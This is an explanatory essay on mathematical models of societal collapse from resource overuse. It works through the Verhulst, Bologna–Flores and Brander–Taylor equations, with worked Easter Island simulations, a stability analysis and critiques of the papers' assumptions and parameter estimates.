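# Mathematical models of societal collapse from resource overexploitation, and what they imply for long-run civilisational risk

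## Overshoot, carrying capacity and collapse: what the models describe

Models of societal collapse from resource overexploitation treat a society as a population living off a resource that it can use up. The simplest consist of two linked equations, one for the number of people and one for the stock of forest, soil or game that supports them. Depending on the starting values and a few rates, the population settles at a steady size, overshoots and shrinks, or declines towards zero.

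Economists, ecologists and physicists have built models of collapse from resource overuse since the 1990s, at first to explain how the people of Easter Island supposedly ruined their own society. Some have since asked what the same mathematics implies for modern civilisation. The Easter Island account is now seriously disputed. Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, regard it as proven wrong, but they still see merit in the economists' model of the island because it can produce either a collapse or a steady state with very few adjustable parameters.

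### Three outcomes under one word

"Collapse" can mean a loss of social complexity, a loss of population, or extinction. Archaeologists usually mean a loss of complexity. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The signs include fewer ranks and specialised occupations, weaker central control, less monument building and trade, and a smaller territory under one government. Tainter counts a loss that takes more than a few decades as decline rather than collapse.

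A society can collapse in this sense without anyone dying. The Western Chou dynasty lost control of China in 771 BC, but the centuries of division and war that followed also produced Confucius and the classical schools of Chinese philosophy. In Mycenaean Greece, by contrast, palaces, writing and skilled crafts disappeared after about 1200 BC and the population also fell, by 75 to 90 percent according to estimates that Tainter cites.

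In his popular book *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond counts a drastic fall in either population or complexity as a collapse. Tainter (2006), in *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse*, objected that this lumps unlike events together. For example, Tainter would not call the end of Norse Greenland a collapse, because the settlers died or left and no simpler society took their place.

Tainter's own definition has a weakness too, because shedding complexity can help a society survive. In *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) give the example of the Byzantine Empire, which drastically cut its government in the seventh century and recovered. That seems to count as a collapse under Tainter's definition. They propose reserving the word for a pervasive, hard-to-reverse loss of capacity that leaves a society unable to meet its people's basic needs.

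The basic models have no variables for rank, writing or government, so a steep fall in one of their curves represents a collapse of population. Evidence that people stopped raising monuments bears on such a collapse only indirectly. Extinction differs from both population collapse and social collapse because nobody remains to rebuild. The EA Forum's entry *civilizational collapse* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord counts a worldwide collapse among the main types of existential catastrophe only if civilisation never recovers.

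### Growth towards a fixed limit

A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years for as long as the rate holds. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added a ceiling to this picture in 1838. In his logistic equation the growth rate falls in proportion as the population fills the available room:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C)

Here N is the population, dN/dt its yearly change, r the growth rate of a small and well-supplied population, and C the carrying capacity, the largest population the available resources can support. If r is 2 percent and C is 10,000 people, a population of 100 grows by 1.98 percent a year. At 5,000 the growth rate is 1 percent, which adds 50 people a year. At 9,900 the population gains about two people a year, and at 10,000 it stops growing.

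If a population's growth slows as soon as room runs short, the population levels off as it nears its carrying capacity and cannot overshoot. This depends on the response being instant. If births reflect the food supply of twenty years ago, the population keeps growing after it reaches the limit. The University of Leeds teaching page *Delay, Overshoot And Oscillation* describes how such a population passes a fixed carrying capacity and then oscillates around it. A companion page, *Delay, Overshoot And Collapse*, covers the case in which the surplus population reduces the carrying capacity itself, as when a herd destroys the grassland it feeds on and then crashes.

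### A limit that people can lower

Bologna and Flores (2010), in *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse*, turned the ceiling into a moving quantity in about the simplest way possible. They made it proportional to a resource stock that the population harvests. They concede that this choice is "quite arbitrary" and defend it on grounds of simplicity. In a common notation, which replaces the letters of the individual papers, their two equations are:

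dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(cR))

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aNR

The stock R regrows logistically towards its maximum, and the harvest aNR reduces the stock. The carrying capacity is cR, so it shrinks whenever the stock does.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| N | Population | 100 people at the start |
| R | Resource stock | 1,000 units at the start |
| K | Maximum stock, the size it reaches when nobody harvests it | 1,000 units |
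| g | Regrowth rate of a small, unharvested stock | 2% a year |
| a | Harvest rate per person, the fraction of the stock that one person removes in a year | 0.000008 |
| c | Support ratio, the number of people that one unit of stock can support | 10 |
| r | Growth rate of a small, well-supplied population | 2% a year |
| M | Minimum viable population, below which survival over a stated period is unlikely | Absent from these two equations |

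With these invented values, the untouched stock could support 10,000 people, the same ceiling as in the logistic example. A thousand people remove 0.8 percent of the stock each year. The numerical solution below is rounded to the nearest fifty people.

| Year | Population (N) | Carrying capacity (cR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 700 | 8,650 |
| 150 | 1,650 | 6,900 |
| 200 | 2,900 | 4,300 |
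| About 225 | 3,150 | 3,150 |
| 250 | 3,000 | 2,450 |
| 300 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| 400 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Long run | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The long-run level is 2,000 people. The population passes it around year 165, when the remaining stock could still support about 6,000, so little yet limits growth. But the harvest is already removing 1.6 percent of the stock a year, and regrowth replaces only about half of that. A delay arises, although none is written into the equations, because the stock takes time to run down and the population responds to how much is left, not to how fast it is shrinking.

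If overshoot means that a population exceeds its current carrying capacity, it begins only at the peak, around year 225. From then until about year 400, there are more people than the stock can support, and the population falls. William Catton, who systematised the term in 1980, set a stricter standard. His definition of carrying capacity, as Tainter quotes it, is the population that a habitat can support indefinitely. By that measure, the society overshot sixty years earlier, while resources still looked plentiful.

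The population also never comes near 10,000. If the resource stock R starts no higher than its maximum K, and the population N starts below cK, then N can exceed cR but not cK, because it would stop growing before it got there. Bologna and Flores give an example in which the population reaches almost three times cK, which these equations can produce only if the stock starts above its maximum.

For humans, Catton defined carrying capacity relative to a specified technology and organisation. Tainter remarks that this qualification may make the concept moot, since people change both. His objection applies to a and c, which are constant in the equations. A society that learns to feed more people from each unit of stock raises c, and one that learns to harvest faster raises a. These changes have opposite effects on where the society ends up.

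### Equilibrium, stability and damped oscillation

An equilibrium is a combination of population and stock at which neither changes. In the example that requires two things. The population must equal its carrying capacity, N = cR, and regrowth must match the harvest, g(1 − R/K) = aN. Solving the pair gives

R = K / (1 + acK/g) and N = cK / (1 + acK/g).

With the values in the table, acK/g is 4, so the stock settles at 200 units, a fifth of its maximum, and the population settles at 2,000. At these levels, people remove 1.6 percent of the stock each year, and the stock regrows by the same amount.

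An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as it does here. Suppose an epidemic kills 200 of the 2,000 people. The smaller population harvests less, so the stock recovers a little and the population starts to grow. It is back at 2,000 after roughly 70 years, but by then the stock is above 200 units, so the population keeps growing to about 2,040 before the larger harvest brings the stock back down. The population then slowly declines again, in a damped oscillation where each swing is about a tenth the size of the one before.

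The arithmetic behind this is short. Write n and q for the small fractional departures of population and stock from equilibrium. Near that point the equations reduce to

dn/dt = 0.02(q − n) and dq/dt = −0.016n − 0.004q.

The solutions circle the equilibrium once in about 390 years, and their distance from it shrinks at 1.2 percent a year. Bologna and Flores found that the equilibrium is stable for all positive values of the rates. The approach to it always oscillates when g equals r, as here, and never does when g is a quarter of r or less.

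However, a society can decline severely on its way to a stable equilibrium. If the regrowth rate in the example is cut to 0.2 percent a year, the pace of a very slow-growing forest, and nothing else changes, the equilibrium population drops to about 240. The population still peaks at about 2,400 around year 200, because early growth hardly depends on regrowth. A century later it has fallen by more than half, and it keeps declining towards 240 without a rebound. The equilibrium is as stable as before, but the population ends up about 90 percent below its peak. In the first run, it fell by about 40 percent over some 175 years, which is hard to call a collapse on any reading of "rapid". The same two equations produce both outcomes, so overshoot alone does not determine how severe the decline will be.

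Neither run can end in extinction, because a population that starts above zero in these equations stays above zero, even if it falls to a fraction of one person. Modellers therefore have to take the minimum viable population M from outside the equations. If M were 500, the slow-regrowth society would be on its way to extinction and the other would survive.

### From Malthus to the present models

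The idea goes back to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow geometrically and food production only linearly. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, redraws the argument as a feedback loop that tends towards balance, because more people leave less food for each and less food means fewer people. Ester Boserup later replied that population pressure also drives people to farm more intensively, though at a falling return to each hour of work. Verhulst's equation expressed the limit mathematically, and models of cycles then came from the study of chemistry and animals. Lotka (1920), in *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems*, observed that the oscillations so far derived from chemical theory died out, and then found a biological system whose oscillations would continue for ever. Volterra (1928) studied species that live at one another's expense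 and whose numbers fluctuate about a mean. In the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model, predators multiply, eat down their prey, starve, and let the prey recover. In the early 1970s Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, and the team behind *The Limits to Growth* built far larger computer models of the world economy. The economists James Brander and M. Scott Taylor returned to two variables in 1998, with people as the predator and Easter Island's resources as the prey. HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) followed in the 2010s and added stored wealth and a division between elites and commoners. Badoual and colleagues have since added resources that never regrow.

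### What can count as evidence

Mathematics can establish what follows from a set of assumptions and whether the result still holds when they change. Overshoot still occurs under some changes. *The collapse of ecosystem engineer populations* (2017) used a model of a species that alters its own habitat, which ecologists seem to have devised with beavers in mind, and again found overpopulation followed by collapse. It concluded that more detailed modelling of human societies would probably change little. That conclusion is too strong, because the model cannot represent farmers like Boserup's, who respond to scarcity by changing the feedback itself.

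Experiments can test the behaviour assumed in the equations. Researchers can let people harvest a shared resource under different rules and see whether they exhaust it, or track an animal population that outgrows its food. The researchers control the conditions, but the stakes are small, the periods are short, and no experiment includes a state or a religion.

Excavated remains, pollen and radiocarbon dates spanning centuries of real societies' history can show when a forest disappeared and roughly when settlements emptied, which is enough to refute a model that gets the sequence wrong. It is harder to establish why a society collapsed. Roman points out that most societies had survived earlier shortages, so a shortage just before the end does not explain why that one was fatal. Tainter reviewed the archaeological literature in 2006 and found no confirmed case of a society collapsing because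 overpopulation or mass consumption had degraded a resource. Modellers often sidestep the difficulty by calibration, choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches a historical record. A good match is then only weak support for the model, since other numbers or equations might match equally well. Roman warns that the most elaborate simulations risk becoming "a very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise".

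Comparing many societies can show whether collapse follows resource stress more often than survival does, but only if the sample includes societies that survived and the same definition of collapse is used for every case.

The world as a whole is a single case, and its history is unfinished. Global data on population, output and pollution can show whether a forecast has been accurate so far, but they are little help in predicting a later turning point, as the example above shows. At year 100, the logistic equation with its fixed ceiling gives 695 people, and the equations with a depletable stock give about 690. A census could not show which equations a society was following, though one population is heading for 10,000 and the other will peak at 3,150 and shrink.

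## The Brander–Taylor model: a population living off one renewable resource

In Bologna and Flores's equations, a shrinking forest lowers the limit on population. Brander and Taylor's earlier paper, *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998), links the resource to population through food. People eat what they harvest, and how much they eat determines whether births exceed deaths. Brander and Taylor wanted to explain why Easter Island's population seemed to have risen and then fallen steeply, while the other major islands of Polynesia had apparently avoided this.

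Brander and Taylor called their model a Ricardo–Malthus model. It combines Malthus's link between food and population growth, the economist David Ricardo's simple account of production that depends on labour, and, from fisheries theory, a resource that anyone may harvest.

### Forest, harvest and births

The stock R represents the island's forest and soil combined, and it regrows logistically, as in Bologna and Flores's equations. K, which Brander and Taylor's paper calls the carrying capacity, is the maximum amount of forest the land can hold, not the maximum number of people.

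A person who spent a whole period harvesting would bring in αR units, where α measures the productivity of tools and skills. The total harvest is proportional to both the number of workers and the remaining stock. But the islanders also make other things, such as tools, houses and statues, and Brander and Taylor give them preferences under which they always devote the same share of their labour, β, to the harvest. As the forest thins, each unit of food takes more labour, and people cut their consumption in exact proportion, so the labour they devote to it stays the same. The harvest per person is therefore αβR, and the total harvest for N people is aNR, where a = αβ.

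That term assumes open access. Each worker compares a day's harvest with what the same day would yield in the other trade, and ignores that taking a tree today leaves less for everyone tomorrow. The forest has no owner to charge for access or close it when trees become scarce, so each person keeps removing the fraction a of the stock, however little remains.

Without any harvest, deaths would exceed births at a rate m. Each unit harvested per person raises the growth rate by f, through more births, fewer deaths or both. The two equations are then:

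dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aNR

dN/dt = N(faR − m)

The Brander–Taylor model is the Lotka–Volterra model with a limit on the prey's growth. Brander and Taylor defend the rule for births as a fair description of most premodern societies, but note that it fails for rich modern ones, where population growth tends to fall as income rises.

For Easter Island, Brander and Taylor measure time in decades, so the rates below are roughly ten times the yearly rates. Anderies and Bozicevic give the same values in a runnable version of the model.

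| Symbol | Meaning | Value per decade | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Maximum stock | 12,000 units | A convenient scale, similar in size to the population |
| g | Regrowth rate | 0.04 | A palm that takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit |
| a | Harvest rate per person | 0.000004 | Productivity α of 0.00001, times 40% of labour |
| f | Response of population growth to harvest | 4 | Population grows only if about half the stock remains |
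| m | Net death rate without harvest | 0.1 | A loss of 10% a decade if there were no resource |

The run begins with 40 settlers and an untouched forest. In the first decade each settler harvests 0.000004 × 12,000 = 0.048 units. Multiplying this by f gives 19.2 percent, and subtracting m leaves population growth of 9.2 percent a decade, or just under 1 percent a year. The population can never grow faster than this, because the stock starts at its maximum.

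### Equilibrium, cycles and dying out

The population holds steady when each person harvests exactly m/f, which is 0.025 units a decade. That requires aR = m/f. The stock holds steady when people remove the same fraction of it as regrowth replaces, so aN = g(1 − R/K). Solving the pair gives

R* = m/(fa) and N* = (g/a)(1 − R*/K).

With the Easter Island values, R* is 6,250 units, or 52 percent of the maximum, and N* is about 4,790 people.

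Neither g nor K appears in the formula for R*. If the forest grew twice as fast, the island would end up with twice as many people, the same forest stock and the same harvest per person. Population growth would absorb the whole gain, as Malthus expected.

The population equation has no term that directly slows growth as the number of people rises. Growth stops only when the stock has fallen to R*, and by then the population may be far above N*. In this model, overshoot means that there are too many people for regrowth to replace what they harvest.

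To find out when the system oscillates, let n and q again be the small fractional departures from equilibrium. Near that point the equations become

dn/dt = mq and dq/dt = −g(1 − R*/K)n − g(R*/K)q.

The last term damps the motion, since a stock above its equilibrium regrows more slowly. The other two drive it: a large stock makes the population grow, and a large population makes the stock shrink. Solutions proportional to e^(zt) must satisfy

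z² + g(R*/K)z + mg(1 − R*/K) = 0.

The system oscillates when this quadratic has no real roots, which happens when

g(R*/K)² < 4m(1 − R*/K).

For Easter Island, the condition holds as long as g is below about 0.71 per decade, nearly eighteen times the assumed value. Near the equilibrium, one full cycle takes almost 1,500 years, and each swing is about a fifth the size of the one before. Pezzey and Anderies (2000), in *Some Further Economics of Easter Island*, remark that if the model were right and settlers had arrived three thousand years earlier, Captain Cook would have found a very stable society that modern environmentalists might admire.

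However, the inequality only tests whether the population oscillates, and it holds even if the population exceeds its final level by just 1 percent before settling back. A boom and bust requires g to be well below the threshold, so that the forest keeps shrinking long after the population has outgrown it.

If R* is at least K, the population dies out, because even an untouched forest yields too little per person for births to match deaths. Brander and Taylor prove that if R* is below K, every starting point with some people and some forest eventually leads to the equilibrium. Taylor (2009), in *Innis Lecture*, attributes this resistance to catastrophe to two features of the standard resource model: a stock regrows fastest in percentage terms when little of it is left, and harvesting becomes less productive as the stock shrinks. If the forest had a tipping point below which it could not recover,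 reaching the equilibrium would no longer be guaranteed.

### The simulated history of Easter Island

Brander and Taylor start the run in AD 400. They report a population of about 10,000 some 900 years later and a low point in the resource stock about 250 years after that, close to 1500, although those intervals add up to about 1550. Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, puts the simulated population peak at around 1250. Solving the equations in continuous time, as in the rounded figures below, gives a peak of about 10,200 people just after 1200. Calculating in ten-year steps, which Brander and Taylor may have done, would delay the peak by thirty or forty years.

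| Year | Population (N) | Resource stock (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 12,000 |
| 700 | 600 | 11,800 |
| 900 | 3,200 | 10,800 |
| 1000 | 6,000 | 9,600 |
| 1100 | 8,900 | 7,900 |
| 1200 | 10,200 | 6,300 |
| 1300 | 9,300 | 5,200 |
| 1400 | 7,500 | 4,700 |
| 1500 | 5,800 | 4,600 |
| 1600 | 4,500 | 4,800 |
| 1700 | 3,700 | 5,100 |
| Long run | 4,800 | 6,250 |

Whelan (2021), in *Population & Resources*, divides such a path into four phases. First the population grows while the forest shrinks, and then both decline. Next the forest recovers while the population keeps falling, and finally both grow until a weaker cycle begins. Here the population starts to fall when the stock drops below 6,250 units. The islanders are then harvesting about 4 percent of the stock per decade, while less than 2 percent regrows, so the forest keeps shrinking for nearly three more centuries. Without outside contact,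 the population would have reached its lowest level, about 3,000, in the 1930s.

The model's population falls by about 65 percent between its peak and the first European visit in 1722, but never by as much as a quarter within one century, so it is doubtful whether this counts as a population collapse. The equations cannot produce an abrupt fall, because with m at 10 percent a decade, the population would take about seventy years to halve even if the whole forest disappeared at once.

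Brander and Taylor also use the slow pace of depletion to justify assuming open access. They recognise that some societies create rules to protect a shared resource, but doubt that the islanders would have seen the need. Even at its fastest, depletion would have removed no more than 5 percent of the forest in a typical lifetime of about 30 years. A palm planted by an adult would rarely have borne fruit before that person died. Merico finds this hard to reconcile with a society that could carve and move giant statues, and cites later estimates that about 40 percent of islanders lived to between 40 and 55.

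### What the run took from the historical record

Brander and Taylor started their simulation with 40 people at the time of settlement, in about 400. Any founding group from 20 to 100 would have changed the results little. In the record they wanted to reproduce, the population peaked at about 10,000 in about 1400, though published estimates range from 7,000 to 20,000. They knew that record when they chose the model's rates, so they were fitting the population peak rather than predicting it.

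The height of the simulated population peak is no evidence for the model. If f were twice as large, a were half as large and 80 people had landed instead of 40, every population figure in the table would double, but the dates and stock figures would stay the same. The values of f and a were chosen so that settlers could feed themselves with about 20 percent of their working time, and so that population growth would stop at around half the maximum stock and never exceed 1 percent a year. These conditions don't rule out the doubled figures, because they constrain only the product of f and a, which is the same in both cases.

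Dates and proportions are a better test. The simulated population peaks 100 to 200 years before the estimated date of the real peak. The published run gives about 3,800 people for 1722, against an estimate of 3,000, and about 3,400 for 1774, against Cook's estimate of 2,000. These figures are the closest the model comes to predictions, although the economists already knew the estimates. The simulated decline is roughly the right size overall, but the population falls by only about a tenth between 1722 and 1774, while the two estimates imply a drop of a third.

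The model fits the forest record less well. In the account that Brander and Taylor used, the palms were gone by about 1400, and the first European visitors found no trees suitable for moving statues. The simulated stock, however, never falls below 38 percent of its maximum and is recovering by 1722. The curve for R therefore cannot serve as a history of the palm forest, though the mismatch does not refute the model outright, because R includes soil as well as trees.

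The model also has difficulty accounting for the end of statue carving. Brander and Taylor match the centuries of high simulated population to the period of intense carving, between about 1100 and 1500. Carving then stopped, but people in the model keep giving 60 percent of their labour to statues and other goods throughout the decline. Pezzey and Anderies object that "for people still to carve statues while babies starve seems unlikely behavior", and they revise the model so that hungry people return to harvesting.

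Brander and Taylor claimed only "tentative support" for their explanation, and their starting date has since come into doubt. Rull and Stevenson, in *The Prehistory of Rapa Nui (Easter Island)*, report proposed settlement dates from 400 to 1300. With the model's original rates, a landing in 1200 would put the population peak around the year 2000. It would also give about 3,700 people in 1722, which matches the estimate of 3,000 as well as the published run does, but the population would still be growing and almost nine-tenths of the forest would be standing. The 1722 population estimate is therefore consistent with a society either before or after its peak, and the loss of the forest is the evidence that distinguishes the two.

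### Slow palms and fast palms

Other Polynesians had much the same crops, tools and customs, and they also cleared forests. Brander and Taylor singled out the palm as what set Easter Island apart. Botanists had identified it in 1984 as the Chilean wine palm, which grows nowhere else in Polynesia and takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit even in good conditions. The coconut and Fiji fan palms that dominate other islands take seven to ten years, but cannot grow in Easter Island's cooler climate.

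The economists raised the forest's growth rate, g, from 0.04 to 0.35 a decade to represent the faster-growing palms, and changed nothing else. The population then peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, an overshoot of less than 1 percent. Because the forest regrew quickly, it stayed close to the level at which regrowth matched the harvest, and the population levelled off almost as it would under a fixed ceiling. They report that even with g at 0.15 or 0.2, the fall after the peak would be too small for archaeologists to notice.

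Brander and Taylor describe their conversion from years-to-fruit into a regrowth rate as "plausible but very rough". Trees keep growing after their first crop, and the resource includes soil. Even a large error would matter little to the argument, since a rate of 0.15 would do nearly as well as 0.35. The population of 42,000 is harder to accept. Easter Island covers about 165 square kilometres, so the density would be more than 250 people per square kilometre, above the 200 that the same paper quotes as unusually dense for the Maya lowlands. In the model, smoother growth comes with a ninefold larger population, because N* is proportional to g. A real island with faster-growing palms and a modest population would therefore have to differ from Easter Island in some other respect as well.

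Independent evidence connects slow plant growth with forest loss. According to the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *UH Anthropologist Examines Deforestation Across the Pacific*, Rolett and Jared Diamond compared Pacific islands on nine variables and found that low rainfall and cooler latitudes, both of which slow growth, predisposed islands to deforestation, as did small size, isolation and old, nutrient-poor soils. This supports the ecological half of the explanation, but it does not show that populations on islands with slow plant growth overshot and declined.

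New Zealand's South Island might be a second case. Its settlers lived partly off slow-growing forests and moa, giant flightless birds that they hunted to extinction. Archaeologists disagreed over whether the population then fell or only stopped growing. Brander and Taylor also concede that differences in institutions could explain the whole pattern, with some Polynesian societies managing their resources better than others.

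### Islands that lost their people

Polynesians once lived on twelve other islands that were uninhabited when Europeans found them. All but one have relatively little land or other resources, and Brander and Taylor suggest that the resource's carrying capacity, K, was too small there to meet the condition for survival. They write that settlers could have arrived, run down the resource and died out.

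Their equations do not support the middle step. If R* is at least K, the settlers' harvest is too small from the day they land for their numbers ever to rise. On an island with a maximum stock of 5,000 units and the other values unchanged, a group of 40 would shrink by 2 percent a decade and take about 350 years to fall to 20, barely reducing the forest in that time. An island just above the threshold is a better candidate. With K at 6,500 units, the equilibrium is about 385 people, few enough that a run of bad luck could wipe them out, though the equations do not include random events.

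The threshold also assumes that a stays the same as islands get smaller. On an island half the size with equally dense forest, a worker would presumably bring home as much food as before. That would be twice the fraction of a stock half as large, so a would double and aK would not change. The settlers would then have the same chance of a positive growth rate. The smaller island would support half as many people, but its size alone would not make them die out.

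### Better harvesting technology

Suppose that the islanders, settled at their equilibrium, acquire tools that double a. Each person's harvest doubles, and the population starts to grow by about 1 percent a year, but the forest now loses twice as much as it regrows. When the system settles again, the stock has halved to 3,125 units, each person harvests the same amount as before the new tools, and the population has fallen from 4,790 to about 3,700.

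Better harvesting tools can raise or lower the final population. At equilibrium each person harvests m/f, so the population equals total regrowth divided by m/f. Regrowth is greatest when the stock is K/2, half its maximum. More efficient harvesting lowers the equilibrium stock R*, which raises the final population if R* is above K/2 and reduces it if R* is below.

| Harvest rate per person (a) | Equilibrium stock (R*) | Equilibrium population (N*) |
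|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | None below K | The population dies out |
| 0.000003 | 8,333 | 4,070 |
| 0.000004 (Easter Island run) | 6,250 | 4,790 |
| 0.000008 | 3,125 | 3,700 |
| 0.000016 | 1,563 | 2,170 |

This forest could feed at most 4,800 people indefinitely, only a few more than the final population in the Easter Island run. With these numbers, open access barely lowers the final population, and the harm is in the centuries of overshoot and decline before the population settles.

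In Whelan's example, the population surges to more than twice its long-run level and then crashes. Cutting the harvest rate by 40 percent raises the equilibrium stock from 37.5 to 62.5 percent of its maximum. Regrowth is equal at those two levels, so the final population is the same, but it overshoots only slightly. Whelan suggests that Easter Island's equilibrium stock was probably below half its maximum, so a lower harvest rate would have supported a larger population in the long run. Brander and Taylor's parameter values put the stock just above half, where cutting the harvest rate by a quarter would have reduced the long-run population by about 700.

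## The Bologna–Flores model and its condition for extinction

In Brander and Taylor's model, a population dies out only if even an untouched forest could not feed people well enough for births to match deaths. Bologna and Flores (2008), in *A simple mathematical model of society collapse applied to Easter Island*, derived a different condition for a society that has already grown large and run down its resource. They call it a collapse condition, but it concerns extinction, because it depends on whether the population left at the end is too small to survive. Such loose wording is common in this literature. Merico surveyed some thirty articles on models of the island and found none with an operational definition of collapse.

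### Why the equations never reach zero

Bologna and Flores's equations are the ones that produced the first example of overshoot above:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(cR))

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/K) − aNR

The earlier formula for the equilibrium population is easier to read when inverted:

1/N* = 1/(cK) + a/g, or N* = cK/(1 + acK/g).

The quantity cK is the number of people an untouched stock could support, and g/a is the number whose combined harvest would cancel the fastest possible regrowth. N* is always smaller than both, and it lies just below the smaller one when the two are far apart.

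Bologna and Flores found this equilibrium stable for all positive rates, and the behaviour of small disturbances shows why. With n and q again standing for the fractional departures of population and stock, and R* for the equilibrium stock,

dn/dt = r(q − n) and dq/dt = −g(1 − R*/K)n − g(R*/K)q.

Solutions proportional to e^(zt) must satisfy

z² + (r + gR*/K)z + rg = 0.

Both coefficients are positive, so the two roots have a negative sum and a positive product. The roots are therefore either both real and negative or complex with a negative real part, and in both cases the disturbance decays.

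That argument covers only small disturbances, but the result holds more widely. The equations have the same form as the Leslie–Gower model, an older description of predators and prey. *Global asymptotic properties for a Leslie-Gower food chain model* (2011) reports a proof that this model always has exactly one equilibrium at which both species survive, and that both populations approach it from any starting point at which both are present.

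In Brander and Taylor's model, even a tiny population shrinks when the forest is thin. Growth in Bologna and Flores's model depends instead on the number of people per unit of resource stock, so ten survivors on a nearly bare island will multiply as long as the remaining stock can support more than ten people.

### Adding a minimum population

Extinction therefore has to come from outside the equations. Bologna and Flores argue that a species needs some minimum number of individuals for genetic diversity, social structure and finding mates. If the equilibrium population N* is below that minimum, M, they count the society as doomed. Putting N* < M into the first form of the equilibrium gives

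a/g > 1/M − 1/(cK).

When M is much smaller than cK, the last term is negligible and the condition reduces to aM > g. This means that even the smallest viable population would remove a larger fraction of the stock each year than could ever grow back.

The condition concerns only the final population, not how or when the population reaches it. A population that oscillates can dip below M before settling at an equilibrium above it. If N* is only slightly below M, the population may take many centuries to fall below M.

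The initial population is also a difficulty, because Bologna and Flores begin with a few dozen settlers, who multiply into thousands. If M were 1,000, those settlers would have died out. A reasonable reply is that a small group with plenty of food soon grows out of danger, while a population stuck at a low equilibrium stays exposed to bad luck. But then M depends on the population's growth rate as well as its size.

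Modelling births and deaths as random removes the need for a fixed cut-off. Moreno-Spiegelberg and Aguilar (2026), in *Noise-induced excitability*, built such a model for populations that degrade their own environment, with invasive species, plants and microbes in mind. In the model, some populations die out before they expand, and others boom and then disappear straight after their first crash. Whether most survive that crash depends on the strength of the random fluctuations and on how slowly the environment responds compared with the population. If human societies behave similarly, the low point after a crash may matter more than the equilibrium that Bologna and Flores's condition tests.

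### Estimating the harvest rate on Easter Island

To apply the condition, Bologna and Flores needed a value for the harvest rate per person, a. They reasoned that harvesting dominated the last stage of deforestation, so the stock shrank by roughly the fraction aN each year. A stock that shrinks at a steady rate falls to about 37 percent of its starting size in 1/(aN) years. Setting this equal to the duration of deforestation, τ, gives

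a ≈ 1/(τN).

Bologna and Flores took a duration of 100 to 300 years and a final population of about 3,000 from Clive Ponting's *A Green History of the World*. A duration of 300 years gives 1/(300 × 3,000), or 1.1 millionths per person per year, and 100 years gives 3.3 millionths. The 2008 paper also allows a final population of 2,000, which would raise the upper figure to 5 millionths.

The estimate contradicts the model in one respect. Bologna and Flores treat the final population as the equilibrium population, at which the stock is constant because regrowth replaces everything people take. The same 3,000 people could not also have caused a continuing decline. At equilibrium, their combined harvest could not exceed the fraction g, so a could not exceed g/3,000. The 2008 paper assumes a regrowth rate of 0.001 a year for palms, which makes that limit 0.33 millionths, less than a third of the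 lowest estimate.

A better method would add up the years that everyone spent harvesting while the forest shrank. If regrowth is negligible and the stock falls from R₀ to R₁, then

a = ln(R₀/R₁) / (person-years of harvesting).

If an average of 5,000 people destroyed 95 percent of the palms in 200 years, then a is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, divided by a million person-years, or about 3 millionths. This falls within Bologna and Flores's range because two of their shortcuts have opposite effects. Using the population after the decline undercounts the harvesters, which makes their estimate of a too high, while treating a 63 percent loss as complete deforestation makes it too low.

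Even this method depends on the island's population, which is among the most disputed parts of its history. An average of 2,000 people would imply a value of 7.5 millionths for a. The method also attributes every lost tree to people. Bologna and Flores mention that rats, which arrived with the settlers, may have sped up the damage, and any palms lost to rats should be excluded when estimating a.

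Brander and Taylor's harvest rate for the same island is 0.000004 a decade, or 0.4 millionths a year. Bologna and Flores's estimates are about three to eight times as high. At Brander and Taylor's rate, 3,000 people would need more than 800 years to cut the stock to 37 percent, even if nothing grew back. The two rates measure different things. Brander and Taylor chose theirs from the share of labour that people needed to feed themselves, and their stock includes soil, which outlasts the trees. Bologna and Flores worked backwards from the disappearance of the palms. The harvest rate therefore depends on what a modeller counts as the resource, so a rate from one model cannot be used in another as a measure of how effective Polynesian tools were. Bologna and Flores do apply theirs to another society, the Maya city of Copán, as a test.

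### How large the minimum would have to be

Neither paper contains the following calculation, which combines their figures. It uses Brander and Taylor's regrowth rate, 0.004 a year, and assumes the untouched island could support 10,000 people. The population would die out under the exact condition if M exceeded the equilibrium population in the third column. The last column gives the cruder threshold from aM > g.

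| Source of the harvest rate | a, in millionths a year | Equilibrium population (N*) | Rough threshold (g/a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brander and Taylor | 0.4 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Bologna and Flores, low estimate | 1.1 | 2,700 | 3,600 |
| Bologna and Flores, high estimate | 3.3 | 1,100 | 1,200 |

The rough rule works well only in the last row, where g/a is far below 10,000. In the other rows, it overstates how large M would have to be.

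With Bologna and Flores's estimates of a, extinction occurs only if the minimum viable population exceeds a threshold of 1,100 to 2,700. *Model of Easter Island Collapse Might Reveal Message for Today*, a news article about the 2008 paper, reported that the islanders needed a larger minimum population than the island could support. The island's history gives little support to that claim. Brander and Taylor use an estimate of about 3,000 inhabitants in 1722. They record that slave raids and smallpox later reduced the population to 111 in 1877, after which it grew again. Immigration helped, so the recovery does not show how small an isolated group can safely become, but it makes a minimum in the thousands hard to defend for this island.

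In the 2008 paper, Bologna and Flores also simulate a history, using r = 0.01, g = 0.001, a = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and an untouched resource that could support 20,000 people. They report a peak of about 7,000 people and an equilibrium of about 2,000, "in very good agreement with the archeological data". But the formula for N* gives about 490 people for these values. An equilibrium of 2,000 would require a regrowth rate g of about 0.0044, more than four times the value they used.

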